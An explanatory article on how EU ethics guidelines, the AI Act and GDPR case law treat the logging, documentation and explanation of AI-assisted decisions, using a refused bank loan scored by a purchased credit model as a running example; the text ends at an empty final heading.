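# Explaining and tracing AI decisions: what must be logged and documented, and how far explanations can go

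## What does the requirement ask for?

Ethics bodies and lawmakers want decisions involving artificial intelligence (AI) to be traceable and explainable. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the data, model version, rules and people that produced it. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable account of why a system produced an output, or of the human choices around the system. In the European Union, both requirements appear in the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The 52 members of an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the guidelines at the request of the European Commission, which published them. The guidelines are not binding, but *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the recitals of the AI Act, the EU's later law on the subject, refer to them.

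A refused loan shows what the demands mean in practice. Suppose a software company has trained a model on past loans and sold it to a bank. An applicant fills in a form, and the model uses their income, existing debts and repayment history to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay. This score is 18 per cent, and the bank's policy advises refusal above 15. A loan officer, who is free to depart from the policy, reads the score with the rest of the file and refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

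The software company is the provider, the body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work, and the applicant is the affected person. A log is a record of events that software writes automatically while it runs, such as the inputs the model received at 14:32 and the 18 per cent it returned. Technical documentation describes how the provider designed, built and tested the system, and is the same for every applicant.

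### Who wrote the Guidelines, and how

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members came from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. They had nine months, met nine times, and had to adopt the text by consensus so that no faction could impose its views on the others. They released a draft on 18 December 2018, received over 500 comments in six weeks, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

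Some of those comments were hostile. Critics feared "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. Smuha thought it was misdirected to criticize the text for being voluntary, since the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group cannot make law. The experts seem to have shared part of this worry. They urged the EU in a second report, in June 2019, to consider mandatory traceability and auditability for systems that can significantly affect people's lives.

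The Guidelines are meant to go beyond listing principles, which an organisation can endorse without changing anything it does. They therefore derive seven requirements from four ethical principles, one of which is "explicability", and turn the requirements into an assessment list, a set of questions for an organisation to ask itself. Transparency is one of the seven requirements. The European Commission's summary applies it to "the data, system and AI business models", and the full text divides it into traceability, explainability and communication.

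### Traceability, explainability and communication

Under traceability, the experts wanted an organisation to document its decisions and the data sets and processes behind them, including how it gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms it used. So the bank should know which past loans the model learned from, which version was running on the day of the refusal, what information the model received about this applicant and what it returned. The provider holds much of this information, so even a bank with good logs of its own may be unable to comply if its contract doesn't secure access to it.

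The main use of these records is to find errors. In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the expert group AI HLEG acknowledged that traceability cannot always show why a system reached a decision. The group thought it could still show how the decision came about, and that this would often be enough to find a mistake. In the loan case, for example, if the applicant's monthly income is €1,300 in the log but €3,100 on the form, a reviewer can see the error without knowing how the model works.

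Explainability, the broadest part of the requirement, covers in the Guidelines both a system's technical processes and the related human decisions, such as the decision to use it in a certain area. On the technical side, people should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. Anyone whose life a system significantly affects should be able to demand a suitable explanation, in good time and in terms that fit the listener's expertise. The bank would then need one explanation for the applicant and another for its supervisor, who may want error rates and validation reports that would be useless to the applicant. The Guidelines also warn that an organisation might have to trade some accuracy for explainability, or the reverse.

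Communication is less demanding for this bank. It mainly means that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and an applicant who fills in a form and talks to a human officer is unlikely to mistake a machine for a person. The applicant may well not know that a model scored the form, however, which is a more serious gap. The experts also wanted organisations to tell users what a system can and cannot do, including how accurate it is. Here the bank owes that information to the loan officer, who cannot judge how much weight to give a score of 18 per cent without knowing how many past applicants with that score defaulted.

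### Explanations that no model contains

At the end of the passage on explainability, the Guidelines also call for explanations of an AI system's design choices, the rationale for deploying it, and the degree to which it influences and shapes the organisation's decision-making. The stated purpose is "business model transparency".

In the 2018 draft, the experts used that phrase to mean that people are "knowingly informed of the intention of developers and technology implementers". They held that this mattered ethically, as did transparency about the technology.

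Even full access to the model would not show how much the score influenced the decision. With the model's parameters, code, training data and enough computing power, the applicant's lawyer could work out the score of any applicant, real or invented. But another bank could use an identical model differently. At the applicant's bank, officers see the score before they open the file, and they depart from the policy in one case out of two hundred. At the other bank, officers write down a provisional decision before they see the score, and they often keep to it when it conflicts with the score. The score influences decisions far more at the applicant's bank, but to find that out the lawyer would have to study office procedure, screen layouts and the officers' past decisions.

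Design choices are visible in the model, but the reasons for them are not. The lawyer can see that postcode is not among the inputs, but not whether the provider left it out for fear of discriminating against poor districts or because it added nothing to the model's accuracy. Those reasons reflect very differently on the provider. The model also contains no record of why the bank deployed it. The bank may have wanted fewer defaults, or quicker decisions with fewer officers. If it wrote its reasons down, they are in a business case or committee minutes. The bank can explain the deployment and its own procedures, but it probably has to ask the provider why postcode was left out.

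A refused applicant often only wants to know what to change before trying again. But an applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know which part of the decision to challenge. At a bank where officers almost never depart from the score, there is little point in appealing to the officer's judgement, and the applicant would do better to challenge the score or the policy.

### From the pilot list to ALTAI

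The experts turned these demands into questions twice, and the two sets differ. In the 2018 draft, they asked whether an organisation had set criteria for deploying its product, but not about influence on the organisation's decisions. They added that question in the assessment list of April 2019. According to Smuha, the group was sceptical about releasing this list by the deadline because it had run out of time to try the questions on a few real uses first, as planned. It proposed a pilot instead, and organisations could test the list and send comments from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The AI HLEG published the final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020.

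The explainability parts of the two lists compare as follows.

| Question to the organisation | Pilot list, April 2019 | ALTAI, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| How far can people understand the system's decisions? | Yes | No |
| How far does the system influence the organisation's own decision-making? | Yes | No |
| Why did the organisation deploy this system in this area? | Yes | No |
| What is the system's business model? | Yes | No |
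| Did the organisation look for the simplest and most interpretable model? | Yes | No |
| Does the organisation explain the system's decisions to users? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it continuously survey users on whether they understand them? | No | Yes |

Only two questions remain in the 2020 list, and neither concerns the organisation's reasons. The definition of explainability also changed. In 2019 it covered technical processes and "related human decisions", but in ALTAI it covers technical processes and "the reasoning behind the decisions or predictions that the AI system makes". The narrowing looks deliberate, because a wish for a shorter list could explain the missing questions but not a new definition of about the same length. This is an inference from the wording, and nobody in the group seems to have written down a reason. ALTAI's introduction mentions fifty in-depth interviews with companies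 and two questionnaires, but not what changed as a result. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part and that their feedback showed where the list still needed tailoring. Neither it nor the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), the page that presents the final version, mentions these questions.

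Commercial secrecy is one possible reason that ALTAI dropped questions found in the 2019 Guidelines, but it cannot explain the change by itself. ALTAI has a caveat, under auditability, that information about business models need not always be openly available, but the Guidelines already had the same caveat next to those questions. An organisation can also assess its own business model without publishing the answer.

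Traces of the old questions remain elsewhere in ALTAI. Under human agency, an organisation has to consider whether end-users could over-rely on the system and whether it has procedures to prevent this. This comes closest to the dropped question about influence, but it concerns a risk, so a bank could have a training course against over-reliance and still not know how often the score determines the decision. Under communication, a question covers informing users of the "purpose, criteria and limitations" of the system's decisions. According to the glossary entry on accountability, whoever is responsible for an action must be able to explain their "aims, motivations, and reasons", which is close to what the 2019 sentence required, but no question in the list covers it.

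It is also somewhat unclear who should receive the explanations. According to the introduction to the explainability part, those directly and indirectly affected must, as far as possible, get an explanation they understand, so that they can contest the decision. But the two questions that follow refer only to "users", while ALTAI uses a separate word, "subjects", for the people a system affects. On a strict reading, the bank could answer yes to both questions after explaining the scores only to its own staff and not to the applicant.

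On traceability, by contrast, the final list is more specific than the draft. The draft focused on how developers built and tested a system. The questions in ALTAI cover individual decisions: whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a certain decision and which model or rules led to it, and whether it has adequate logging to record the system's decisions and recommendations.

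This strengthening matters because, according to the same list, it is "not always possible" to explain why a model has generated a particular output and which combination of input factors contributed. ALTAI calls such cases "black boxes", a term that usually means a system whose inputs and outputs are visible while the path between them is not. An organisation may then have to rely on traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation a case needs depends on the context and on how badly an error would hurt someone. The experts had already put nearly the same words in the Guidelines, under the principle of explicability, and in ALTAI in 2020 they moved them next to the questions that an organisation has to answer.

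The fallback is sensible but limited. With good logs, an applicant can learn how the refusal came about. The experts had admitted in 2018 that logs would not provide the reason for the score. The abandoned questions can be answered even when the model is a black box. A bank whose model nobody can interpret can still count how often its officers depart from the score and say why it bought the model. Such explanations would have fitted naturally into the fallback.

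ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment tool, and organisations may add questions to it. The sentence about influence, design and deployment still stands in the Guidelines, but a bank that works only from ALTAI's final list could complete it honestly without seeing that sentence.

### Four questions inside one "why"

The applicant's "why?" can mean at least four things, and the texts of 2018 to 2020 do not always keep them apart:

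1. What happened?
2. Why did the model give this output?
3. What difference did the output make to the decision?
4. Why does the organisation use this system, built in this way, for this task?

Records show what happened, if someone kept them. They establish that version 3.2 of the model received certain figures and returned 18 per cent, and that a named officer entered a refusal nine minutes later. The other questions depend to some extent on knowing what happened, since nobody can explain a score without knowing which model produced it and from what inputs. But even if a bank has a complete record of the case, someone has to examine the model to find out why those figures led to 18 per cent and not 9.

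An explanation of the score can be correct but irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the officer refused because a payslip looked forged, and would have refused even if the score had been 5 per cent. The bank explains how existing debts raised the score, so the applicant pays them off, applies again with the same payslip and is refused again. To know what difference the score made, the bank would have to compare the officer's decision with the one the officer would have made without the score, which no log contains because it never happened.

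The question of why the bank uses the system differs from the others because the answer is the same for every applicant and should have existed before anyone applied. It is also the question for which a bank can most easily make up a good answer afterwards. A committee paper from the year of purchase is therefore better evidence of why the bank bought the model than a statement its lawyers draft after an applicant complains.

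## What records does the law require?

The Guidelines and ALTAI are not legally binding. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, turns part of the traceability requirement into legal duties, but only for high-risk AI systems, the classes of system it regulates most heavily. These include credit scoring, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the example of a score that stops someone from getting a loan. The software company and the bank in the loan example will therefore both have to keep records from 2 December 2027, the date to which the EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the amended articles.

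### Technical documentation and instructions for use

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and must keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give the authorities enough information to check this. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the reasons for the main design choices. Small and medium-sized providers may supply the same elements in a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category. Eligibility depends on the provider's size, not on how many people its system affects, so a start-up whose model scores applicants for ten large banks could use the simplified form.

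People outside the company may never read this documentation. Some high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks them before sale. Credit scoring falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, but only the biometric systems on that list currently involve notified bodies, according to the recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The maker of a credit model therefore assesses its own compliance and writes the documentation for an authority to read on request.

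The bank receives instructions for use under Article 13, but it has no right to the technical documentation under Article 11. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", they must also contain information that helps the bank interpret the output.

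That last item probably covers how many past applicants with a score of 18 per cent defaulted, which is what the loan officer needs to know about that score. The requirements for explanation are weaker. The instructions have to describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but again only where applicable, so a provider whose model has no such ability seems to have nothing to describe. Article 13 does require the system to be designed transparently enough for the bank to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but a bank could do both without knowing why the model gave this applicant 18 per cent.

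Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how the bank can collect, store and interpret the logs. This could be important, because a bank can only keep logs that it knows how to extract from the software.

### What must a log contain?

Article 12 is mainly a duty about design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 12*. The system must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

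1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
2. helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which means watching how the system performs after sale;
3. letting the deployer monitor the system in operation.

Reviewing or explaining an individual decision is not among the purposes.

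Article 12 specifies minimum log contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. It has no such list for other systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Biometric identification logs must contain the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Recording who verified the result helps an authority check compliance with Article 14, which normally requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

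How much this matters depends on how one reads the three purposes. Suppose the software company logs errors, restarts and version changes, plus monthly average scores for each age group. If the average score of older applicants suddenly rises, the bank and the provider will notice, so the log partly serves all three purposes. But it has no entry for the application at 14:32, so if the model received an income of €1,300 from a form that stated €3,100, nobody could discover the error from the log.

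The company could argue that it has complied, but Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and the purpose of a credit model is to score individual people. A bank that monitors such a model would also want to catch wrong inputs, which it can't do from monthly averages. I find the case against the company clearly stronger, but a provider has to infer this requirement from general wording, and no court can have settled the point because the duty does not yet apply.

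Even on a generous reading, Article 12 leaves part of the decision unlogged. The log covers events in the AI system, but the officer may refuse the loan in separate software or in a paper file. The log for a biometric match must include the names of the people who checked the result, but Article 12 does not require the credit log to identify the loan officer or to show whether the officer read the score before or after the payslips.

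### How long must the records last, and who can see them?

For ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must keep the technical documentation, its quality-management documents and its declaration that the system conforms to the Act. If the provider goes bankrupt within that time, the Member State where it is established sets the conditions under which the documents remain available to the authorities.

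The period for logs is much shorter. Providers must keep them for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26(6). The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, so six months may not be enough. If an applicant complains after eight months, the provider could still have a full description of the model, but nobody may have a record of what it did with the application. Credit disputes can easily start later than that, so a lender that deletes its logs after exactly six months takes some legal risk.

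Other laws can change the period. Both articles allow EU or national law to set different rules, especially on data protection, and a log of applicants' incomes and debts is personal data. A separate rule requires financial institutions to keep the logs as part of their documentation under EU financial services law. For the bank in the example, that law will probably matter more than the six-month minimum, but the articles do not make clear whether the minimum also applies.

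The provider and the deployer each have to keep only the logs "under their control". If the model runs on the bank's own servers, the bank probably holds the logs. If the bank sends each application to the software company over the internet, the company holds most of them, and the bank may have little more than the score that came back. None of the record-keeping articles gives the bank a right to copies. The Act requires a written agreement on information and technical access between a provider and its component suppliers, with an exception for free and open-source components, but this requirement doesn't cover the bank's dealings with the provider. The bank therefore has to secure access to the logs in its own contract with the software company.

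| Record | Who keeps or supplies it | For whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | National authorities | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | No period in Article 13 |
| Logs under the provider's control (Articles 12, 19 and 21) | Provider | Authorities, on a reasoned request | A suitable period, at least six months |
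| Logs under the deployer's control (Article 26(6)) | Deployer | Article 26(6) names no recipient | A suitable period, at least six months; financial institutions keep them with their financial services records |

Authorities have fairly strong powers to see these records. Under Article 21, an authority that gives its reasons can demand the information needed to show that a provider's system conforms, as well as access to the logs the provider controls. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can also obtain the provider's training and testing data sets where they need them for their tasks. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. An equality body that suspects discrimination can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which can ask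 the provider or the bank for them.

The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems directly, order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. This power would be useful in many disputes, but the Office's exclusive powers mainly concern systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. They do not cover a purpose-built credit model.

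None of the articles in the table gives an applicant the right to see the log of their own case. An applicant who wants an answer from the bank has to rely on other rights, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86.

### Do technical standards fill the gap?

Defenders of the Act's brief wording can reasonably reply that EU product laws commonly set the goals and leave the engineering to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily than legislators can amend a law. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. It may comply by other means, but must then itself show that they are good enough.

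The relevant standard for logging is a draft, prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN and CENELEC, which are European standards organisations, are writing it in response to the Commission's standardisation requests M/593 and M/613. They sent the draft to their members for comment on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 given in a standards catalogue. The catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date.

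The draft adds to Article 12 by requiring the provider to decide what level of traceability suits its system, based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If the harm in any of them is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so discriminatory refusals are in principle included. It is unclear whether a refused loan is irreversible, since the applicant can try again next month but may have lost the house by then. The provider makes this judgement, and it has an interest in deciding that the harm is reversible because keeping logs for less time costs less.

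The draft's definition of traceability is more troubling. For the purposes of Article 12, it means the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Because this is a test of the product, Version 3.2 could always pass it and the bank might still be unable to find out which income figure the model received for one applicant. ALTAI's test was more demanding because it covered whether an organisation could trace the data behind a certain decision.

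The draft is also unlikely to supply the missing list for credit scoring, because CEN and CENELEC are writing it for all sectors. Its contents page groups the events to log by purpose, such as post-market monitoring or support for the deployer, and has a separate part on remote biometric identification with headings for the same four items as Article 12. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, mentions risk management activities through which the provider identifies the appropriate events. A careful provider of credit models would very probably decide through this process to log each applicant's inputs and score, but a careless one might not, and could cite its own risk analysis in defence.

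The European draft also relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025), which covers common logging capabilities and an information model, a shared description of what log entries consist of. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one fits it into the AI Act and provides the link to the presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, but Smith noted then that neither standard was finished. The catalogue lists 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

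If both dates hold, providers will have about six months between publication of the logging standard and the start of their duties. The EU must also cite the standard in the Official Journal before anyone can benefit from the presumption. If the standard is delayed by another fifteen months, it will appear in the second half of 2028, well after the duties begin. A related draft on human oversight was open for comments until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

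Meanwhile, people who must check compliance borrow from other sources. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translated the Act into practical checks for assessors. They sorted its duties under eleven headings. Seven came from the 2019 Guidelines, and they added record keeping and technical documentation because the Guidelines only partly covered them. One check, taken from a manual for auditors, is that the system's actions and decisions are recorded in logs that reveal any tampering. This check is sensible, and stricter than Article 12, which doesn't mention tampering.

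Providers of AI agents, systems in which a model takes a series of steps towards a goal, face even more uncertainty. A log may show that an agent searched a database, read a document and then recommended refusal, but lack the information needed to work out which step caused the recommendation. Mahale (2026) argues in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that nobody has established what an agent's records must contain to make this possible, and proposes a specification.

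### The delay of 2026

The amending law postponed the duties in this section and the Act's other main requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the delay because adoption took several steps, each with its own date. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, as its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows, and the Council of national ministers followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, when the two institutions signed it. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before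 the duties were originally due to begin.

According to the recitals, the delay was due to late standards, other late guidance, and Member States' slowness in setting up their authorities. The European Parliament and Council believed this made compliance more of a burden than they had expected and risked a significant rise in costs. Their view has some merit. A software company that designed its logs in early 2026 would have done so before the draft standard went out for comment and might have had to rebuild them a year later, and in several countries it might also have had no authority to consult.

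Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives the EU more time. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little about logs could also object that the delay fixes nothing, since the amendment left Article 12 unchanged. The article's three purposes for logging are no clearer, and it still sets no minimum contents for credit-scoring logs.

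Mahale points out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logs and documentation that could support an explanation are not compulsory until December 2027. For those sixteen months, a loan applicant may ask a bank for an explanation even though the AI Act does not require the bank to keep the evidence for it. Most banks surely keep some records anyway, for their supervisors and their own protection, so the gap is probably smaller in lending than in hiring, for example.

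The reasons for the delay also apply to some duties more than others. It is fair to wait for a standard before deciding in detail which events a new system should record. But a bank needs no standard to keep the logs its software already writes, so the legislators could have let Article 26(6) apply on time. They chose to move whole blocks of the Act together, which is simpler but also delayed an easy part of traceability.

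The treatment of older systems may matter most in the long run. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals' generous reading of this rule, if the software company lawfully sells one copy of its credit model by 1 December 2027, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. The delay therefore gave providers sixteen more months to bring exempt systems to market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a model that only private banks use has no such deadline.

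How many credit models stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders have to retrain their models from time to time, because the economy changes and old data become a poor guide to new borrowers. If retraining the same kind of model on newer loans leaves the "design" unchanged, the exemption could last for many years. Otherwise, most credit models will come under the Act fairly soon. The recital does not address retraining, but the Commission could settle the question in the guidelines it has to issue on the high-risk requirements.

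### Record duties outside the EU

The EU puts most of the documentation duty on the provider, but US regulators placed it on the bank using the model. For well over a decade, American banks worked from guidance on model risk issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and another banking supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Under it, banks themselves were expected to document their models, including those they bought, in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limits and its assumptions. Such a bank has a strong reason to demand information from its supplier, whereas a European bank under Article 13 can comply by following the instructions it receives, even if they contain little information about the model. Singapore took a lighter approach to AI agents. The framework it published in January 2026 is voluntary, so a company that keeps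 no logs does not legally breach it.

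## What explanation is an affected person owed?

The record-keeping duties serve authorities and companies, so an applicant who wants reasons from a European bank has to rely on two other rules. A rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, concerns the logic of automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system.

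### When a score counts as a decision

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The controller, the body that decides why and how to process the personal data, must provide this information. The right is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the wording that the EU's highest court has interpreted so far, Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.

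In the loan example, an officer refused the loan, so the word "solely" seems to exclude the applicant. Any lender could then avoid the duty by having an employee confirm the software's recommendations.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, made this much harder. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

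The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all applicants whose score was too low. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe no explanation, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

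Officers at the applicant's bank depart from the policy in one case out of two hundred, so the score settles the outcome about as often as in the German case. But SCHUFA produced a score for somebody else to use, while this bank runs a purchased model itself. Its lawyers could argue that the judgment only fills the gap that arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. I think this argument is weak, because the Court also relied on the broad meaning of "decision", and an applicant should not have fewer rights against a bank that does its own scoring. At the other bank, where officers write down a provisional decision before seeing the score and often keep to it, the GDPR right probably does not apply.

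The Court set no percentage for "strongly". Applicants also cannot know how often the bank's officers depart from the score, so their right depends on evidence that the bank holds.

### What the bank has to explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" to obtain it. The information she received showed her to have very good credit standing, despite the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had done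 its duty, although it had supplied nothing new, and CK had to go to court again.

The second court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed the data used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores that the same rule had produced over twelve months, so that CK could check all this.

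The Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the mechanism used, even when the model is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible.

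The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient for the agency to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened had one thing been different. For example, the loan applicant's score might have been 14 per cent instead of 18 with €5,000 less debt. The Court did not hold that a counterfactual is always enough, but a bank that provides one is in a much better position than a bank that sends a list of inputs. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also describes the standard as covering both which data the controller used and how it used them.

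The word "actually" may turn out to be the most demanding part of the judgment. It requires a faithful explanation, one that states what produced the output rather than something merely plausible. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting did not fit the refusal, and the Court held that the agency had to explain how it had reached the result of the "actual" profiling.

CK still can do little to test the explanation herself. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for her to check its accuracy, and the expert's list was meant to make that possible. The Court of Justice confirmed that a different part of Article 15 lets her check her own personal data, but it did not require the agency to give her the formula or the other scores. A loan applicant who suspects the bank's explanation is false would normally have to complain to the data protection authority,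 which can demand all the information it needs.

### Who decides about trade secrets?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret exempted it from explaining further, and Austrian law generally denied access to information when disclosure would compromise such a secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but it should not refuse the person all information.

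This settles who does the weighing but gives little guidance on how much a secret should count. An authority in one country might let an applicant see the weight of each factor, while an authority elsewhere might allow only a few counterfactuals. The process can also take years. CK won her first ruling in October 2019 and was still waiting for an adequate explanation when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

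In the loan example, the software company owns the secret, but the bank still has its duty because the Austrian exclusion also covered third parties' secrets. However, the bank can give an authority only the information it has, which is another reason to secure access in its contract with the software company.

The conflict is probably smaller in practice than lenders suggest. If the bank tells one applicant that €5,000 less debt would have brought the score below 15 per cent, it reveals very little about the model. A competitor who collected thousands of such answers might learn much more, but the bank sends each answer to a different person.

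### What does Article 86 add?

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, which they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be fully automated, and Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, reads the article as covering both partly and fully automated decisions. She also notes that the right is fairly easy to invoke because the affected person judges whether the impact is harmful.

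Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that companies could use this exemption to classify their systems out of the Act's reach, leaving the people affected with no right to an explanation under Article 86. The danger is small for credit scores, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, as Nizioł points out, and a credit score is a profile.

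The bank has to explain the system's "role" in reaching the decision and the "main elements" of the decision itself. The duty to explain the role resembles the question about influence that the Guidelines included in 2019 and ALTAI dropped. Article 86 partly restores that question in a stronger form, because the applicant can demand an answer.

The match is imperfect because the Guidelines were concerned with the organisation's decision-making as a whole, while Article 86 covers one decision about one person. Explaining a system's "role" may also require less than explaining its degree of influence. The bank could reply that the score is one of several sources of information available to the officer, which is true on paper. The applicant would learn far more about the score's role from how rarely the bank's officers depart from the policy. Since the explanation must be "clear and meaningful",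 an answer that omits this looks inadequate to me, but the article does not mention rates or measurements. It also gives the applicant no right to learn why the software company designed the model as it did or why the bank bought it.

### Does Article 86 cover how the model reached the score?

Mahale thinks it does not. He reads the system's role as where its output entered the procedure and how far it determined the decision, and the main elements as the substance of the human decision. Nothing in the article refers to how the system produced its output. The duty also falls on the deployer, so the provider, which knows the model best, owes the applicant nothing under this article. On this reading, the bank could explain that a score of 18 per cent exceeded its limit of 15 and that the officer found no reason to depart from the policy, without explaining how the system arrived at the score.

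BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, wants much more. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for the explanation to include the system's purpose, the specific data it used, and how it used them to reach the outcome. BEUC bases this partly on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment about a "right to an explanation" and "meaningful" information, because Article 86 uses nearly the same words. The Court derived the content of the GDPR right from its purpose, to let people contest decisions. BEUC argues by analogy that an explanation under Article 86 has to let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, because otherwise their right to complain to an authority under Article 85 would be useless.

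The argument from wording is not very strong. The GDPR requires information about "the logic involved", and Article 86 has no such phrase. "Meaningful" describes how good an explanation must be, not what it must cover. The argument from purpose is better, since the Act's recitals also describe the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights. But the bank would find it hard to report on the quality of the training data without a right to the technical documentation.

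A reading between these two seems more convincing, in which the main elements of a decision depend on how the bank makes it. If officers almost always follow the score, the applicant's debts and payment record, which produced the score, are the main elements of the refusal in any ordinary sense, and the bank should have to name them. If an officer weighs the whole file and treats the score as one item among many, the main elements are the officer's own reasons. On this reading, Article 86 would sometimes require the bank to explain the main factors behind a score, but not how the model combined them.

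### Which right applies?

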